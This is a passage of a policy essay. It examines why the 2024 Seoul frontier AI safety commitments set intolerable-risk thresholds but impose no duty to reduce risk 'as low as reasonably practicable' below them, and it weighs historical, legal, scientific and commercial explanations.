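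The best practices in the preamble have a different origin from the thresholds. The British guidance lists six processes that many leading companies had already accepted in July 2023: testing and red-teaming, sharing information, securing model weights, reporting vulnerabilities, identifying AI-generated material, and researching AI's risks. All six reappear in the Seoul preamble. The drafters seem to have put this existing list in front of a scheme of thresholds. That would explain why the preamble applies at every level of risk while paragraphs II to V require nothing more once risk is below the threshold, even if nobody planned a middle region.

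The word "intolerable" is harder to trace. METR wrote of conditions in which continuing would be "too dangerous", and the British guidance defines a threshold by an "unacceptable" level of risk. British safety regulators had used "intolerable" for decades, but it is also an ordinary English word, so its appearance in the commitments doesn't show that anyone borrowed the regulators' scheme.

If descent explains the gap, later company documents should have kept the triggers and added little below them, and most did. In its 2025 comparison, METR counted twelve companies with published policies and described the policies' purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". Anthropic's 2026 promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard is an exception, because it applies whether or not a model has reached a threshold.

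### An ALARP clause in the British guidance

British officials had connected ALARP with frontier AI almost seven months before Seoul. In the UK government's guidance, they told companies that reach a risk threshold to apply the agreed mitigations, then reassess the residual risk to decide whether they need more. They suggested that companies might make that decision using "risk acceptance criteria", "as is standard in many other contexts", such as accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable". At that stage, the Seoul pledge requires only that residual risk stay below the threshold.

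The British example strongly suggests that someone on the British side had thought of applying ALARP to AI. But officials offered it as a single example in a long document, which they called a "potential menu" and not government policy. They did not describe the three regions of the British framework or the test of gross disproportion. The phrase is so common in British risk management that an official might have included it without intending to adopt the whole framework. It is also unclear whether the same people worked on the guidance and the pledge.

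### Was anything omitted?

The drafters may have left this region unspecified on purpose, because a scheme of triggers is supposed to demand little of a model that has not reached one. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, explains the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his example, the developer of a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon must keep it from giving that advice and protect its weights from terrorists. The aim is to contain this danger "while not requiring difficult and costly risk mitigations" for models that don't pose it.

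That reasoning works for a model that lacks the dangerous capability, but less well for one that has it and relies on safeguards to keep its residual risk below the threshold. Karnofsky's example sets a demanding standard for the second kind of model, because even a determined user must "reliably fail" to get the advice. METR likewise wanted developers to prevent help with biological weapons "with very high reliability". A company that met either standard would probably have little residual risk left.

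The Seoul text sets no standard for what counts as enough protection, so a company with a lenient threshold could run a dangerous model with much weaker safeguards than Karnofsky or METR had described. Much of the unspecified region may come from how the drafters turned specific examples into a general promise that sixteen companies could sign. They kept the trigger but dropped the detailed description of sufficient safeguards.

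### Why a trigger was easier to sign

From the start, METR hoped for policies with "broad appeal" that would suit both people who favoured a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could agree to stop if tests revealed a dangerous capability and to continue otherwise. Painter argues that if sceptics are right that the dangers are far away, the policy will not require them to do anything about them.

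An ALARP duty would not allow that compromise, because what it requires depends on how likely people think the danger is today. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and a safeguard would halve its probability. At £2 million for each death averted, a developer that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would value the safeguard at £10 million a year. One that puts it at 1 in 10 million would value it at £1,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the first would have to spend up to £100 million a year on the safeguard, and the second only £10,000. Both could still promise not to release a model that reached a particular threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities.

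The summit added pressure to settle for something simple. It took place only six months after Bletchley, and according to The Guardian, its main achievement was to provide a deadline and an occasion to announce success. Companies had also been slow to keep a more immediate promise, which four developers made at Bletchley, to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly cites a report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

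If the region was left largely unspecified because that made agreement easier, texts with more signatories should contain fewer duties, and a company acting alone should be able to go further. The evidence since 2024 broadly fits. The New Delhi declaration, which 87 countries endorsed in 2026, does not mention thresholds, while Anthropic adopted some duties below its thresholds on its own. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Companies may find it easy to promise to stop at a limit when their models are far from it, and much harder to keep the promise as their models approach it.

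The turn away from thresholds may have other causes, such as governments' growing interest in AI's economic benefits, so the pattern supports the explanation but does not prove it.

### Would a regulator have made the difference?

The British duty depends on a statute, inspectors and courts, whereas the Seoul signatories came from several continents and had no common regulator. This may be why the drafters avoided ALARP, but that is an inference.

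The inference has a weakness, because the drafters used other terms that need a judge. Companies promised to mitigate risks "adequately" and to follow best practice, and no outsider can enforce either promise. British officials also included ALARP in their guidance, even though the guidance was not binding. The lack of legal authority therefore doesn't explain why the companies didn't write down a second duty, even if nobody could have enforced it.

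This explanation also predicts that the second duty would appear once governments began to legislate. British ministers saw the voluntary pledge as a first stage. LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024) reports that, on the day the companies signed, Donelan said cooperation at the summits would help to form domestic law. In a January written answer to the UK Parliament (2025), a new government said it still intended to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models. These requirements would "build on the voluntary commitments" from Seoul and Bletchley.

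The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the planned bill would make companies' existing commitments legally binding. If so, the bill would have given legal force to the Seoul thresholds without adding a duty below them. In July 2025, ministers were still relying on persuasion. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that they expected the signatories to "stand by their agreements" and said the AI Security Institute was discussing the frameworks with all the major developers. The House of Commons science committee has asked ministers whether voluntary commitments remain sufficient after an incident, or whether they are considering further statutory requirements.

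The EU provides a better test because it has a law and a regulator with the power to enforce it. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI still requires no further safeguards once a company has shown that its risks are acceptable. Yet the same law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk as far as technically feasible. European legislators could write and impose such a duty, so the lack of a regulator cannot be the whole reason it is absent elsewhere.

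### Was the science too immature?

The signatories' statements show that they considered the science unfinished. In the pledge, the companies cited "the evolving state of the science" as a reason their approaches might change. The next day, in the AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers acknowledged the need to advance the science of AI safety.

Supporters of scaling policies wanted companies to begin anyway. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for releasing risk-management measures early and improving them through use, much as AI companies do with their products. He describes the first if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that many of the tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived a year or two later. A short text with room for revision would suit that plan better than detailed obligations.

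However, the difficulty of estimating risk affects the upper limit at least as much as a duty below it, and the companies accepted the upper limit. British officials suggested ALARP in the same guidance in which they called the science of AI evaluation "nascent". They allowed companies to use qualitative criteria for accepting risk, so they evidently did not think such a criterion required precise estimates.

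If immature science was the main obstacle, the gap should have begun to close as the methods improved. Karnofsky expected greater emphasis on formal standards within one to two years of September 2024, and thought regulation based on tested commitments might follow. By 2026, Anthropic was publishing regular reports on residual risk and government institutes had agreed on guidance for testing, but neither had adopted a general duty to make every reasonable reduction in risk. Better measurement makes such a duty easier to apply, but someone still has to decide to impose it.

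### Did the drafters leave smaller risks to existing law?

The pledge concerns severe risks, and Anthropic's 2023 policy was likewise limited to catastrophic risks. Other rules might have seemed adequate for the rest. For AI risks in general, the ministers at Seoul encouraged safe development "in line with applicable domestic and international frameworks". Karnofsky writes in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment that if-then commitments don't suit harms that build up through many small incidents well, because they work best where a company can prevent a few distinct catastrophes.

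British policy has continued along these lines. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the government said that existing expert regulators would oversee AI, using the AI Security Institute's findings (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). That month, a member of Parliament asked whether the government had a defined threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that his department's role was to promote responsible AI innovation and uptake. He treated "defining thresholds for harm" from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as part of managing the risks of those weapons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

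This division of labour can explain why the pledge contains no rules on biased hiring software or everyday fraud, but not why it leaves risks below the intolerable line largely unspecified. Those risks can still be severe, because the threshold depends on how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. A company cannot leave the remaining chance of a catastrophe to consumer or employment law just because its own estimate is slightly under the limit.

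### Who gains from the gap?

Companies draw the intolerable line themselves and benefit from having discretion below it. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide what was dangerous and choose voluntarily what to do about it.

Cost matters to the companies writing these policies. Painter says they often ask whether the proposed levels of security are commercially viable. He was told that a start-up with 30 employees might have to halt its research and move the whole team to security work to meet those levels. A duty to keep looking for further safeguards would add to that burden.

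But self-interest better explains why companies kept the gap than how it arose. A motive is not evidence of what happened in the negotiations, and the basic design did not come from companies trying to escape regulation. METR and Karnofsky wanted stronger rules later. METR described scaling policies as a first step that companies could take themselves and expected outsiders to seek higher standards. Karnofsky wrote that governments should ultimately regulate developers "more strictly than how they would regulate themselves".

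Later texts are consistent with a self-interested motive on the companies' part but don't prove it. The second draft of the EU's code had separate wording on mitigating risk below the unacceptable level, but the final version has no equivalent duty. That change suited companies, but this doesn't show that they caused it. Anthropic's voluntary duties below its thresholds are weak evidence against such a motive, because the company can revise them whenever it likes and so gives up little discretion.

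Drafts of the pledge written between Bletchley and Seoul could help explain why the region was left largely unspecified. If an early draft included the ALARP example from the British guidance and a later one did not, somebody probably removed it, and objections from companies or other governments would be the leading explanation. If every draft went straight from the threshold to the promise to stop, the drafters most likely copied the structure of the scaling policies and never considered a second duty for risks below the threshold.
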